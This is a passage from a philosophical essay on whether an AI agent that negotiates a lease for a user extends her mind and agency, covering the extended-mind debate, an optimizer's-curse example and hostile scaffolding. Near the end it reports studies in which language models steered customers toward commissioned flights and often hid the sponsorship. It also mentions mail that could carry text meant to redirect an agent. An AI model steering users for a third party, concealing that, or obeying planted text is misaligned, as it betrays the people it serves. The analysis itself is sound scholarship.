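He supports this with experiments on memory. In some, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then says that everyone has divorced and remarried, so John's wife is now Mary. People learn the new couples more slowly than the old ones, because their memory of the old ones interferes. Someone with a notebook would just write down the new list. In an experiment by Bobrow and Bower, people who made up their own sentence linking "cow" with "ball" remembered the pair better than people who read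 a ready-made sentence. We have no reason to expect a notebook to hold an entry more securely because its owner made it up. Psychologists who put notebooks and brains in one category would therefore have little to say about that category, because most of what they know about memory holds only for the brain.

The same is true of Mara. If a friend asks when her lease ends, she may give the old date for weeks after the renewal, while her agent gives the new one straight away. To predict her answer, we need to know whether she will check with the agent, and we can't infer that from "Mara remembers the date." The difference hardly matters for other purposes, such as predicting roughly when she will start looking for a new flat. For that, we can say that she believes the lease ends in May without saying where the date is stored.

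Rupert also thinks extension fits badly with the aims of AI research. People who build a program for diagnosing illness want one that works for any patient, not a system made up of the program and one patient. The model behind a personal agent is similar, since the provider can run it for many people. Mara's files are different, because they would be of little use to anyone else.

### How much the mind would take in

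Critics of the extended mind also worry that it would have no sensible limit, a problem known as cognitive bloat. Rupert's example is directory assistance. Otto can always call the operator, gets an answer easily and accepts it without question. If that were enough for belief, he would already have a belief about the phone number of every person in the directory.

The problem is worse for Mara, whose agent can search the web. The agent gives her facts from the web in the same style and on the same screen as facts from her own files, and she may accept both without checking. She would then seem to have beliefs about the opening hours of shops in towns she has never heard of.

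Clark and Chalmers could exclude the shops by requiring her to have consciously endorsed the information in the past. Rupert thinks this would undermine their case. He repeats their own doubt about the requirement and adds that conscious endorsement happens inside the person. If an entry counts only because of something that happened inside Otto, it seems more natural to say that he uses the notebook than that it is part of his mind. Chalmers thinks that conditions on endorsement can remove much of the bloat, and he is willing to accept the rest as a surprising truth.

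A more modest defence is that the opening hours are like the fair rent, which Mara can find out without already believing anything about it. This works for information on the web, but not for her own mail. Her agent's files probably include hundreds of newsletters that she never opened, and it would be strange if she believed what was in them. The defender of extension then has to rely on how she uses the files, since she constantly consults the agent about her lease but never about the newsletters.

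### Leonard's tattoos

*Memento's Revenge* takes its title from the film *Memento*, whose hero, Leonard, can't form new memories and hunts for his wife's killer using notes, photographs and tattoos. Another character shouts at him that he doesn't know anything. Clark thinks Leonard may be learning new things all the time, and that the tattoos may hold some of his beliefs.

Clark grants that notebooks don't behave like brains. An experimenter could give Otto a false memory of the colour of a car in an accident, but the same trick wouldn't change a written note. Still, whether Otto retrieves the colour from memory or from his notebook, it will guide what he says and does next. Clark thinks information counts as a belief if the person typically trusts it and it guides her choices in roughly the usual way. If beliefs required all the quirks of human memory, an alien whose recall was slightly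 faster than ours would have none. He also suspects that the processes inside the head differ from one another as much as they differ from a notebook.

Clark and Rupert disagree partly because they use the word "memory" for different purposes. Rupert wants a category that helps psychologists predict how people learn and forget, while Clark wants one that explains actions, such as why someone walked to 53rd Street. Mara's files fit Clark's category well and Rupert's poorly, and no further fact about the files would show which category is correct.

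Other philosophers, including John Sutton and Richard Menary, rely much less on similarity and point out that outside resources are often useful because they complement the brain. A written list doesn't fade or blend with last week's list, and a person with a pencil can do sums that she couldn't do in her head. On this approach, Rupert's experiments are no objection, because they show only that brains and notebooks are good at different things. But a doctor's knowledge also complements her patient's. Complementarity explains why people would want to work with something, but we still need another way to tell when the two have become one thinker.

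Kim Sterelny objects that other people can get at notebooks. Information from outside may be meant to deceive, so people have to be on their guard in a way that they needn't be with signals inside their own bodies. Clark replies that people often lower their guard. Viewers of a short film clip can miss large changes to a scene, and he suggests that this is because they normally rely on the world to stay the same instead of memorizing it. When people trust an outside source this much, it works like an inner one. If Otto began to suspect that someone was tampering with his notebook and checked every entry, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

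Clark thinks Otto is entitled to relax if the notebook is as secure as it needs to be. Mara has less reason to relax. Her agent reads mail from strangers, any of whom could include text meant to change what it does, and it bargains with a party that gains from its mistakes. Sterelny's objection is therefore stronger against her agent than against the notebook.

Chalmers thinks the strongest objection is that the mind lies between perception and action. Clark imagined a woman, Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through a silicon circuit outside her head. Chalmers reports that Adams, Aizawa and Rupert all accept this as extended thinking but reject the case of Otto, who has to look at his notebook and write in it. The skull therefore can't be what matters to them. Mara reads her agent's messages and types her replies, so on this objection the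 agent is outside her mind however well it knows her. Chalmers's best answer is to give up the boundary at perception and action, even if that means revising how we ordinarily think about minds, because a belief stored in a notebook can explain what Otto does just as a belief stored in his brain would. He doesn't think the objection is decisive, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it either.

### Parts that work over time

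Adams and Aizawa's objection assumes that causing something and being part of it are quite different relations. In *Diachronic Constitution*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein trace this assumption to examples like Michelangelo's *David*. At any given moment a piece of marble constitutes the statue, but not by causing anything.

They contrast the statue with a heated fluid between two plates. The fluid stays stable until the temperature difference across it passes a critical value, and then it begins to turn over in rolls called Bénard cells. The moving molecules make up the rolls, and the rolls constrain how the molecules move. This can't happen at a single instant, because rolling takes time. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein conclude that in such systems constitution is a kind of causation, in which the parts and the whole continuously affect each other. *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* uses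 this idea against the charge that defenders of the extended mind confuse causation with constitution. If the idea is right, we can't rule out that Mara's agent is part of her simply because its influence on her is causal.

The idea fits the bargaining less well than it fits an offer that Mara and her agent draft together. The offer develops through a loop that includes them both, but the bargaining loop is between the two agents.

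*Commentary on "Extended Cognition and the Search for the Mark of Constitution"* records Beate Krickel's argument that this account of constitution doesn't settle where the mind ends. The example of the fluid suggests why. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use its molecules to show how parts can make up a whole over time, but nobody doubted that the molecules were parts of the fluid, so we can't learn from the example whether a disputed thing is a part.

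### Changing the part and changing the whole

Some philosophers have hoped to settle the matter by experiment, using a test from the philosophy of science called mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver developed for finding the components of a mechanism. An experimenter changes the suspected part to see whether the behaviour of the whole changes, then changes what the whole is doing to see whether the part changes. The hippocampus counts as a component of memory because damage to it impairs memory and a memory task alters its activity. Cutting off the electricity to a reading lamp can stop a person reading at night, but giving her a harder book doesn't affect the supply, so the supply doesn't count as a component of reading. *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* describes David Kaplan's 2012 proposal to use such a theory to find the boundaries of cognitive systems, in the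 hope of ending the stalemate over where they lie.

Mara's agent easily passes the test. If an engineer changed its settings to give more weight to the freedom to move, Mara would end up with a shorter lease. In the other direction, if Mara decided to apply for jobs in another city and told the agent, it would stop offering the landlord a longer term.

But the landlord's agent also passes the test. If the landlord let it offer a bigger discount, the renewal would turn out differently, and if Mara changed her plans, it would receive different offers and respond to them differently. The landlord's agent should pass if the whole is the negotiation, because it acts for one of the two sides. To exclude it, we have to say the whole is Mara's own decision-making. We then need to know whether her decision-making includes what her agent does, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

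Krickel also concludes, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, that the test alone can't show whether cognition extends, and warns of "trivial extendedness". Others support the test. In *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, Kirchhoff (2017) treats it as a case of the continuous two-way causation found in dynamical systems, and regards it as a way to find the boundaries of the mind. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), including Kaplan, also defend it in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*.

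A recent paper, *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, proposes applying the test to people who use AI. Researchers would alter a model's memory, context or fine-tuning and see whether the person reasons differently. They would also alter the person's goals or prompts and see whether the model's outputs and internal activity change. They would then score the pair on Heersmink's eight dimensions of integration, and count person and model as one extended cognitive system if influence ran both ways and the scores were high on several dimensions. The paper lists ways to measure these effects, such as graphs of the steps in a person's reasoning, but reports no results.

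The part of the test that starts from the person looks too easy to pass. A prompt is an input to the model, and any program that responds to its input will change when the input does. A pocket calculator would pass, since it shows a different answer when someone presses different keys. The test therefore has to rely mostly on the scores for integration, which have no exact cut-off.

Such experiments could still teach us a lot. Suppose researchers replaced the model behind Mara's agent and found that within a month she had become less willing to move house, even when she thought about it without the agent. But Rupert could accept this result, because on the embedded view, too, a tool can change how its user thinks.

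### Ethical questions on either view

Most of the ethical questions about Mara's agent arise whether or not it is part of her mind. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, discusses mental privacy, manipulation and agency. An agent that holds years of Mara's conversations can expose her most private thoughts even if its files are only records of them. Its provider can manipulate her by adjusting what it recommends, just as a dishonest doctor can manipulate a patient without being part of the patient. And anyone who hands most of her decisions to an agent should ask how much control she has kept, even if the agent is separate from her.

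The answer could still affect how serious a wrong is. In *Mind my extended mind*, Palermos describes an argument he made with Adam Carter that damaging a device someone thinks with could literally count as assault if something like the extended mind thesis is true. He has also argued that the information in people's phones and laptops may then qualify as mental data. On the embedded view, someone who wiped Mara's files would have damaged only her property, or a service she pays for. But lawmakers could protect her without deciding where her mind ends. They could punish destroying a wheelchair more severely than destroying a garden chair because of how much its owner depends on it, and treat Mara's files the same way.

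## From an extended mind to extended agency

Suppose the critics are wrong and Mara's files really do hold some of her beliefs. It still wouldn't follow that Mara was the one who traded a longer term for lower rent. Otto's notebook may be part of his memory, but it only tells him where to walk. To show that a delegate extends its principal's agency as well as her mind, we need a further argument, and a reasonable version has three premises:

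1. To act, a person forms an intention, weighs reasons and carries out what she intends.
2. Things outside her body can do some of this work.
3. When they do it under the right conditions, the resulting act is her own.

If all three are true and Mara's agent meets the conditions, then the trade is Mara's own, as it would be if she had thought of it and signed the lease herself. A hired negotiator's signature would only bind her to the longer term.

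### What acting involves

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same list of what goes into acting: forming an intention, being sensitive to reasons, and carrying the intention out. It points out that a device can affect any of these. Mara formed the intention to renew, and the agent carried it out. But her instruction, "renew my lease", left the length of the lease open, so the agent also weighed rent against length and chose a longer term. Older automated systems worked through fixed sets of actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that AI agents interpret vague instructions, which gives them more discretion over how to do a task.

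The first premise may seem too demanding, since someone can catch a falling glass without weighing any reasons. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes a weaker requirement from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A person must be able to justify the act by reasons she has, even if she didn't weigh them beforehand. If Mara has always cared more about money than about being free to move, she could justify the trade as soon as she heard of it.

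The list also leaves out a decision that a personal agent has to make before it works out how to do something, which is whether to act, ask, wait or deliberately hold back. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. Mara settled it herself when she asked for the renewal. If the agent had noticed the date and started bargaining unasked, even the intention to renew would not have come from her. Wu and colleagues add that human agency includes being able to revise one's goals and change course when circumstances change. The premise is roughly right, then, but acting involves more work than it covers, and an agent could take over any of that work.

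### Deadlines, lists and other people

People already get a lot of help carrying out their intentions. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson compare self-control to long multiplication, which most people can do only on paper. Similarly, people who seem to have great willpower have often arranged their lives so they rarely need it. Someone who wants to run before breakfast puts her running shoes in front of the coffee maker. A house that Gerrit Rietveld designed in 1924 has a fold-down chair and a desk next to the entrance, with storage for envelopes and stamps, so its owner could answer letters as soon as she opened them.

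People also use one another in this way. They accept deadlines whose only purpose is to make them finish, and couples may leave the grocery shopping to whoever is less likely to buy junk food. In the classic example, Ulysses orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any orders he gives afterwards.

Heath and Anderson think these supports explain why college students procrastinate much more than the general public, especially in their first two years. They suggest that new students have just lost the parents, rooms and routines that used to keep them working. Students' procrastination is also a poor predictor of their work habits in other settings, whereas we would expect it to continue in their jobs if willpower were a fixed trait inside the head. This is good evidence that self-control depends on a person's surroundings, but a defender of embedded cognition can accept it, because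 a person can depend on something that isn't part of them. Heath and Anderson do say that the artifacts people think with are "more like prosthetics than tools", but hardly anyone would say that Ulysses's sailors were part of him, even though he relied on them to keep him tied to the mast.

A more serious limit applies to Mara's case. *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* (Anderson, 2013) connects the extended will to executive autonomy, the ability to carry out intentions one has already chosen. The running shoes help the runner keep to a plan she made the night before. Mara's agent helps her in the same way when it sends the paperwork before the deadline, but nobody had planned on a longer term until the agent proposed or accepted one. The closest of Heath and Anderson's examples is the partner who does the shopping and so decides what the couple will eat, and that partner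 is plainly a second person.

Devices can also help people notice reasons. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who wants to take other people's feelings into account but often can't tell when he has upset someone. A smart helmet that reads faces and voices alerts him, but he weighs that reason himself and decides what to do. Mara's agent weighed the reasons for her, so the second premise is much easier to accept for Riku's helmet than for the part of her agent that chose the trade.

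### When the act is the person's

Hanson (2009) gives the simplest argument for extended agency in *Beyond the Skin Bag*. Hanson reasons that if an action needs several participants, the agent is all of them together. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the agent is the student together with the database, the computers and the software.

This counts too many things as part of the agent. Hanson admits in a note that the agent behind a car journey would strictly include the fuel, the weather and the state of the road, and proposes to ignore whatever is constant or makes little difference. But a lease needs two parties, so by the same reasoning the landlord and the landlord's agent are part of whatever renewed Mara's lease. Both made more than a little difference. Hanson also argues that because nobody can intend to do the impossible, the intention to walk a tightrope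 belongs to the walker and the rope together, even though only the walker has a will. By that reasoning, the intention to swim in a lake would belong to the swimmer and the lake together, yet we don't count the lake as part of the swimmer.

In *Extended Control Systems*, Gentry (2020) sets stricter conditions and argues that control can extend into a device even if we remain unsure whether thinking can. One of Gentry's examples is a sports photographer whose camera focuses itself. The camera splits the incoming light into two images, measures how far they are out of line, sends a correction to the lens, and repeats this until they match. This all takes less than a second.

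Gentry uses the philosopher Josh Shepherd's account of control. A person has more control the more closely the result matches what she intended, and the wider the range of circumstances in which she would succeed. Her success must also come about in the normal way. If a basketball goes in only because a gust of wind carried it, the player didn't have much control over the shot, even though she got the result she wanted. A camera that keeps sprinters in focus as they run meets these conditions for control over focus. Gentry holds that the photographer and the camera form one control system if the camera uses feedback about what it is controlling, and the photographer delegates the job to it and reasonably expects it to do that job.

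Delegation here means that the device takes on a smaller aim that the person's own aim entails, as the aim of taking clear pictures entails focusing. Renewing a lease entails signing one, so Mara's agent can inherit the aim of signing from her. Renewing does not entail a longer term, because she could have renewed for another year at the old rent. By this standard, her control extends to the signature but not to the trade. If we attribute a broader aim to Mara, such as getting the best deal, it might entail the trade, but that depends on what counts as best for her, and she never told the agent how much her freedom to move was worth.

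Gentry also answers the objection that coupling doesn't amount to constitution. To argue that the photographer and the camera are one controller, rather than two that affect each other, Gentry borrows an idea about groups from Robert Wilson. Wilson argues that the people who run a corporation constitute it because, when it buys a competitor, they collectively do exactly what it does. Likewise, the photographer and the camera together take the same pictures as the system they constitute. Even if this argument works, it shows that a system of photographer and camera takes pictures, not that the camera has become part of the photographer.

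### Whose belief and whose act

The same gap appears in the original case of Otto, because "Otto's belief extends into the notebook" can mean two things. One is that the belief is Otto's and the notebook is part of its physical basis, as certain brain cells are part of the physical basis of Inga's belief. The other is that the belief belongs to a larger system made up of Otto and his notebook. Clark and Chalmers usually write as if the belief were Otto's. But they also suggest that Otto himself is the combination of a biological organism and outside resources, in which case the two readings would be the same. That suggestion needs a claim about the self as well as the mind.

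Attributing the belief to the larger system has some advantages. It resembles a familiar reply to John Searle, who imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching symbols. The man understands no Chinese, but according to the reply, the system of man, rules and symbols does. Attributing beliefs to the system also helps with cognitive bloat. If a student copies his chemistry textbook onto cards and reads from them in the exam, it would be strange to say that he knows chemistry, but less strange to say that he and the cards together do. Similarly, if beliefs about the contents of Mara's unread newsletters belong to Mara-plus-agent, we needn't attribute them to Mara.

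This is less useful for agency, because Mara wanted to do more herself, and it only makes her part of a system that does more. Edwin Hutchins studied a ship's navigation team, whose members work out the ship's position together. We can say that the team worked out the position without saying that any one sailor expanded to include the team. Similarly, if Mara and her agent make up a system that accepted a longer term, it was the system that accepted it, with Mara as one member. She might even object to what it did, as a committee member can object to the committee's decision.

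This weakens much of the support for the third premise. Hanson says that the subject of an action is the whole combination, and Gentry models the photographer and camera on a corporation and its staff. Both argue for a larger agent that includes a person. Heath and Anderson's examples do concern the person's own agency, since the runner who trips over her shoes is the one who shows self-control, but they are mostly about carrying out plans. So there is a fair case that Mara's own agency extends to the signing, and a much weaker one that it extends to the trade.

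### Accepting extended minds and denying extended agents

Tomczyk accepts that a person and an artifact can form one cognitive system. But on the usual philosophical conception, an agent must have intentions and be able to reflect on her reasons, and Tomczyk holds that only the human part of such a system can do both.

This kind of refusal depends mainly on consciousness. On this view, an autonomous agent experiences her acts as coming from herself, which lets her choose between options and ask whether she really wants what she is about to do. Otto's belief about the museum can be in his notebook because he doesn't have to be conscious of it. Chalmers, who defends extended beliefs, argues that consciousness probably doesn't extend, because it requires information that is directly available for controlling behaviour, and words in a notebook have to pass through Otto's visual system first.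 So the notebook may be part of Otto's memory without being part of the agent who decides and acts.

The argument doesn't show that every part of an agent must be conscious, even if every agent must be. Mara's hand isn't conscious, yet it is part of what acts when she signs her name. To exclude her AI agent, we would have to add that whatever settles a decision must be conscious. That is plausible for a choice about where to live for the next two years. But then nobody on Mara's side made that choice in the full sense, since she consciously decided only to let the AI agent choose.

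Tomczyk reaches a different answer by using an enactivist conception of agency, which does not require an agent to have intentions. Enactivists explain thinking through an organism's activity in its environment. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose that an agent is a distinct individual that is the source of its own activity and regulates that activity by its own norms. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from inside her body but are not actions, because they serve no goal of hers. Tomczyk argues that a person and an artifact can jointly meet all three conditions, although the intention and the responsibility still belong to the person.

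This result doesn't help Mara much. Tomczyk grants that an observer's interests partly determine where one system ends and another begins. Fred Cummins gives the example of a cat that moves her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm. The kitten hasn't done anything, but he points out that we could treat the whole family of cats as one agent that has acted. An economist studying rents could just as reasonably treat Mara, her landlord and both of their software agents as one system. Even if we grouped only Mara and her own software agent, the combination would be a larger agent that includes Mara, not Mara herself.

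Telakivi and colleagues think that the bounds of cognition and the bounds of agency are separate questions. We can find out whether a device is part of a thinking process by studying how the process works, but to find out whether it is part of an agent, we have to ask whether the person is in control or something is manipulating her. Their example is Reko, a busy father who uses an AI assistant to plan his days. It schedules his tasks, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop things. After a while his choices come from the assistant rather than from him.

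Reko may be as closely coupled to his assistant as Riku is to his helmet, so a description of the two thinking processes might treat the devices alike. Telakivi and colleagues nevertheless suggest counting the helmet as part of an agent and the assistant as something that suppresses one, because the capacities that make someone an agent belong to the agent, and only the helmet contributes to them. We treat the inside of the head in much the same way. A compulsion to gamble depends on the gambler's own brain, but we still say that it interferes with her choices. So the distinction may not be just a way of counting the devices we approve of. It is hard to tell whether Mara's device is more like the helmet or the assistant.

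### Changing Mara's reasons and taking them away

We can't tell from a good result whether the person brought it about. Someone might steer a wheelchair through a device that reads her brain activity. If an error hands control to the wheelchair's own software, and the software happens to take her exactly where she meant to go, she didn't steer herself there. Mara might likewise be delighted with a lease even though her wishes had no influence on its terms.

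Telakivi and colleagues, like many philosophers, hold that responsible agents must be sensitive to reasons, which suggests a better test. If a delegate extends its principal's agency, it should be sensitive to the principal's reasons. So we first change Mara's reasons and see whether the agent changes its acts to match, then take her reasons away and see whether it stops or asks. An agent that does both may be extending her agency, but one that would have done the same thing regardless has replaced her in that decision.

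Suppose Mara gets a job offer in another city before the bargaining begins and tells her agent that she will probably take it. An agent that passes the first half of the test will turn down the longer term, or pay more for a clause that lets her leave early. The landlord's agent will react to the news too, perhaps by offering a bigger discount, but its reaction serves the landlord. It therefore fails this test, although it passed the one for mutual manipulability.

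If Mara made up her mind on a walk and told nobody, the agent's failure to respond would show very little, because the news never reached it. People's own habits also lag behind their decisions, as when someone who has given up sugar puts it in her tea for another week. It would be more worrying if the agent had the news and still went on as before because it had learned her habits so well. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes assistants that learn a user's stable routines while staying responsive to her changing goals, and these two aims can conflict. If Mara has chosen the cheaper option for years, an agent that has learned this pattern might choose it again after she has changed her mind, acting on reasons she no longer has.

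For the second half, suppose that there is no job offer, but Mara inherits so much money that she no longer cares about the rent. She has no wish to stay longer either. If the agent still gives up her freedom to move for a discount, perhaps because the model treats a lower price as better for any tenant, then the trade didn't depend on her reasons. If it renews on the old terms or asks what matters to her now, then her wish to save money probably was what made the trade worthwhile. Now suppose she buys a house and the agent, which has read the emails about it, signs the lease anyway. It has followed her instruction even though she no longer has a reason to renew. Ferreira is right that a good personal agent must be able to deliberately do nothing.

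The second half needs care, because an agent might follow Mara's reasons when she has them and fall back on a default when she doesn't. Similarly, a driver can be steering even if her car would stay in its lane when she let go of the wheel. Acting the same without Mara's reasons therefore counts against the agent only if it also ignores them when they change.

Researchers could run this test on an agent, though it would be hard to run on a human negotiator. They could copy the agent, edit one copy's files to give Mara a job offer, and have both copies bargain many times with the same landlord's agent. They might find that the agent responds perfectly to her wish to renew but hardly at all to how much she values being able to move. It would then extend her agency in one respect and replace it in another.

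Reko's assistant might seem to match his reasons because it has gradually changed them, so the change in the test has to come from somewhere else, such as an employer's letter. Passing the test can't show that the AI agent is part of Mara, because a good human negotiator would pass easily and is not part of her. The negotiator would drop the longer term when she heard about the job, and she wouldn't sign a lease for a client who had just bought a house. But if the AI agent would have taken the longer term whatever Mara wanted, then Mara did not make that trade, however closely she and the agent are coupled.

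## A notebook that stores and an agent that optimizes

Even if Mara's agent responds to her reasons, it can make a kind of mistake that Otto's notebook can't. A wrong entry in the notebook has no effect until Otto uses it. The agent scores many possible leases and pursues the one with the highest score. If the score differs from what Mara values, the search will tend to pick a lease that scores better than it should by her values. This is the risk of independent optimization, an agent's own search among options by a score that may differ from what its principal values. Clark and Chalmers based the parity principle on examples of rotating shapes and looking up addresses, and it may not apply to something that searches, chooses and signs.

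### Passive and active resources

The best-known examples of extended thinking involve memory, and a memory aid is useful because it stays as its owner left it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that theories built on such examples assume that only the person produces anything new. They contrast AI with a potter's clay, which affects the shape of the pot because the potter keeps adjusting to how it responds, although only the potter has a pot in mind. With generative AI, they write, it is as if the clay had begun "to shape itself by anticipating our movements".

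Otto's notebook is passive in this sense, since it doesn't produce entries of its own. Clark and Chalmers called their view active externalism, but by "active" they meant only that the notebook affects what Otto does now.

An active tool also undermines a common way of judging how closely a tool is integrated with its user, which is by how little she notices it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her shots. She may feel nothing except that she is playing well. With an ordinary racket, that feeling would suggest that the racket was responding only to her. The smart racket anticipates her and changes what she does, partly without her awareness, so the feeling is no longer good evidence that she is directing the stroke. Likewise, if Mara hardly notices her agent, it may be following her wishes very well or making choices she is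 unaware of.

### A hundred leases

An invented example shows how much the search matters. Suppose the agent finds 100 possible leases. Their true values to Mara follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so an average lease is worth 0 and about one in six is worth more than 1. The agent can't see these values. Its score for each lease is the true value plus an independent random error with the same mean and variance. The agent signs the lease with the highest score.

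The highest of 100 draws from this distribution averages about 2.51, so that is what the best lease is worth. The scores are more spread out than the values. Independent variances add up, so the scores have a variance of 2, and the highest of them averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Since value and error vary equally, half of any score is value on average:

expected value = score × 1 / (1 + 1) = score / 2

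The winning lease's true value is therefore about 1.77, half its score. Mara does much better than she would with a lease picked at random, but the best lease would have given her about 0.7 more.

Now suppose Otto writes down the value of a single lease, with a random error of the same size as the agent's. The entry may be too high or too low, but the average error is zero because nobody chose that lease for its high score. The agent's errors do more harm because its search favours leases with large overestimates, and this bias grows with the number of leases it covers.

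| Leases compared | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value of the best lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A longer search still helps Mara, because the true value of the top-scoring lease keeps rising. An honest agent could halve every score before reporting it, and she would then know what to expect. But halving every score leaves the same lease on top, so the agent needs a more accurate score to choose a better one.

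Real agents may have a lot to learn about their users. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a test on 31,865 real online shopping sessions in which language models working from a prompt alone predicted the shopper's next action. The best model was right about 12% of the time, and the models tended to buy more than the shoppers had. The 12% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because guessing someone's next click is harder than knowing roughly what she wants, but an agent that buys too much errs consistently in one direction.

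### The same mistake in the head

Brains also choose by noisy scores. Someone who views twenty flats and takes the one she liked best has probably overrated it, perhaps because she saw it on a sunny afternoon or while the neighbours were out. We still say that she chose the flat, and that the part of her brain that compared the flats is part of her mind. If the agent's search happened inside Mara's head, with the same mistakes, we would call it thinking. So optimizing by an imperfect score doesn't prevent a process from being part of the mind.

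I think this reply succeeds. The agent can compare thousands of leases while a person gets tired after twenty, but that is a difference of degree, and Clark and Chalmers never required an outside resource to be as slow as a brain.

### When the error pays someone else

Suppose the error in the agent's score comes from commissions instead of chance. Landlords pay the agent's provider for each signed lease, and the agent adds the payment to its score. If the commissions, measured from their average and in the same units as Mara's values, vary exactly as the random errors did, the winning lease still scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77 to Mara. But the provider now receives the other 1.77. If the agent ignored the commissions, Mara would gain about 0.7 on average and the provider would lose 1.77. The provider therefore has a good reason to keep the commissions in the score, though nobody in particular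 had a reason to preserve the random error.

We can apply the parity principle to the commission by imagining an implant in Mara's brain that does the same thing, making a flat seem more attractive to her when the landlord has paid the implant's manufacturer. We would be more likely to say that the manufacturer was interfering with how she weighs up the flats. Few of us would recognize the implant's effect without hesitation as part of that process.

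The implant influences Mara differently from an advertisement. A jingle she heard as a child may have changed which brand of tea she likes, and that preference is still hers. The implant responds to what landlords are paying this week, whatever she likes. In the terms of the earlier test, part of her score is sensitive to the provider's reasons instead of hers. By the parity principle, the commission isn't part of Mara's thinking in either the implant or the agent, though the rest of the weighing might be.

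Companies already earn money from advertising in AI products. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI was testing ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its free and cheapest plans, and Google was showing ads in its AI search summaries. Anthropic had said that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. A commission included in the score an agent optimizes would go further than an ad beside an answer, because it would influence the answer itself.

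*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do in that situation. In the study, 23 models recommended flights for a booking company, which suggested but did not require that they favour certain airlines because it earned a commission on those tickets. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, and 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When the customer had asked for a particular unsponsored flight, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored one. When they did, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. They did not state false facts about the flights.

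The models didn't behave quite like the agent in the invented example. The size of the commission had no consistent effect on them, and most responded more to what the customer stood to lose. They recommended the sponsored flight to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor. This is worrying because an agent with access to Mara's bank account can see how much she can afford to lose.

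We know less about how such steering affects people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to pick them than ordinary placement in search results did. But when participants could keep the book or take a dollar, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot may have steered people without leaving them with books they valued less.

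Agents can also counter the influence of someone else's commission. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports a test in which language models chose among sellers on Amazon mainly by price and rating, while Amazon's own algorithm for picking a default seller strongly favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped.

### Hostile scaffolding

Philosophers use the word "scaffolding" for outside structure that changes how much thinking a task takes, such as a month planner or a slide rule. Most of their examples are helpful. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett argue that the ability to rely on such things also makes people vulnerable. They call scaffolding hostile if it undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves someone else's.

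Their main examples come from casinos. On early mechanical slot machines, players could estimate the odds fairly well by watching the reels. In later machines, a random number generator picks the result from a much larger set of outcomes than the reels show, most of which are blanks. The reels still encourage players to estimate their chances, but their estimates are too high. The machine also produces more near misses than the visible reels would by chance, so the player's own reasoning helps keep her at the machine.

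Casinos have also used detailed records of individual players. In 2005, the casino company Harrah's planned a system that would estimate how much each player could lose before she gave up, and would send an employee with vouchers shortly before that point. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine. A long record of one person's behaviour made the scheme possible, and the same kind of record makes a personal agent useful.

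Timms and Spurrett count scaffolding as hostile only if the person who benefits helped bring it about. Suppose a worker spends so long on an attractive planning app that a competitor beats her to a deal. The app is hostile only if the competitor recommended it to her in the hope that this would happen. Random errors in the agent's score are therefore not hostile, even if they happen to benefit Mara's landlord. The commission is harder to classify. It makes the agent worse for Mara than the same agent without it, but she still does far better than she would with a random lease. Timms and Spurrett allow for such cases, because they hold that hostility depends on the task and comes in degrees.

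Someone who learns to predict an agent's random errors can exploit them against its user. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites research in which changes to prices, ratings, the order of products and short persuasive messages shifted shopping agents' choices by large and predictable amounts. A landlord who discovered that Mara's agent overrated furnished flats could put in a cheap sofa and raise the rent, even if no one at the provider wanted this.

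Kim Sterelny doubted that hostile scaffolding would be common. A vandal who printed a false map of the underground would struggle to mislead any particular passenger, because correct maps are all over the network, and he would rarely gain from it. Sterelny thought the danger was mostly in high-stakes, one-to-one negotiations. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls everything around its players, and that phones now give companies similar control over their users. Mara's case fits even Sterelny's narrower worry, because her agent is negotiating her lease, it serves only her, and she has no second copy to compare it with.

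Hostility doesn't settle whether the agent is part of her, and Timms and Spurrett say they are writing about scaffolding, not the boundaries of minds. In one of their biological examples, a virus makes infected gypsy moth larvae climb trees, where they die and release more of the virus. The larva climbs with its own legs and nervous system, but only the virus benefits. This suggests that a part of something can work for someone else's benefit, so Mara's agent could in principle be part of her and still earn a commission for its provider.

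### Who owns the agent's score

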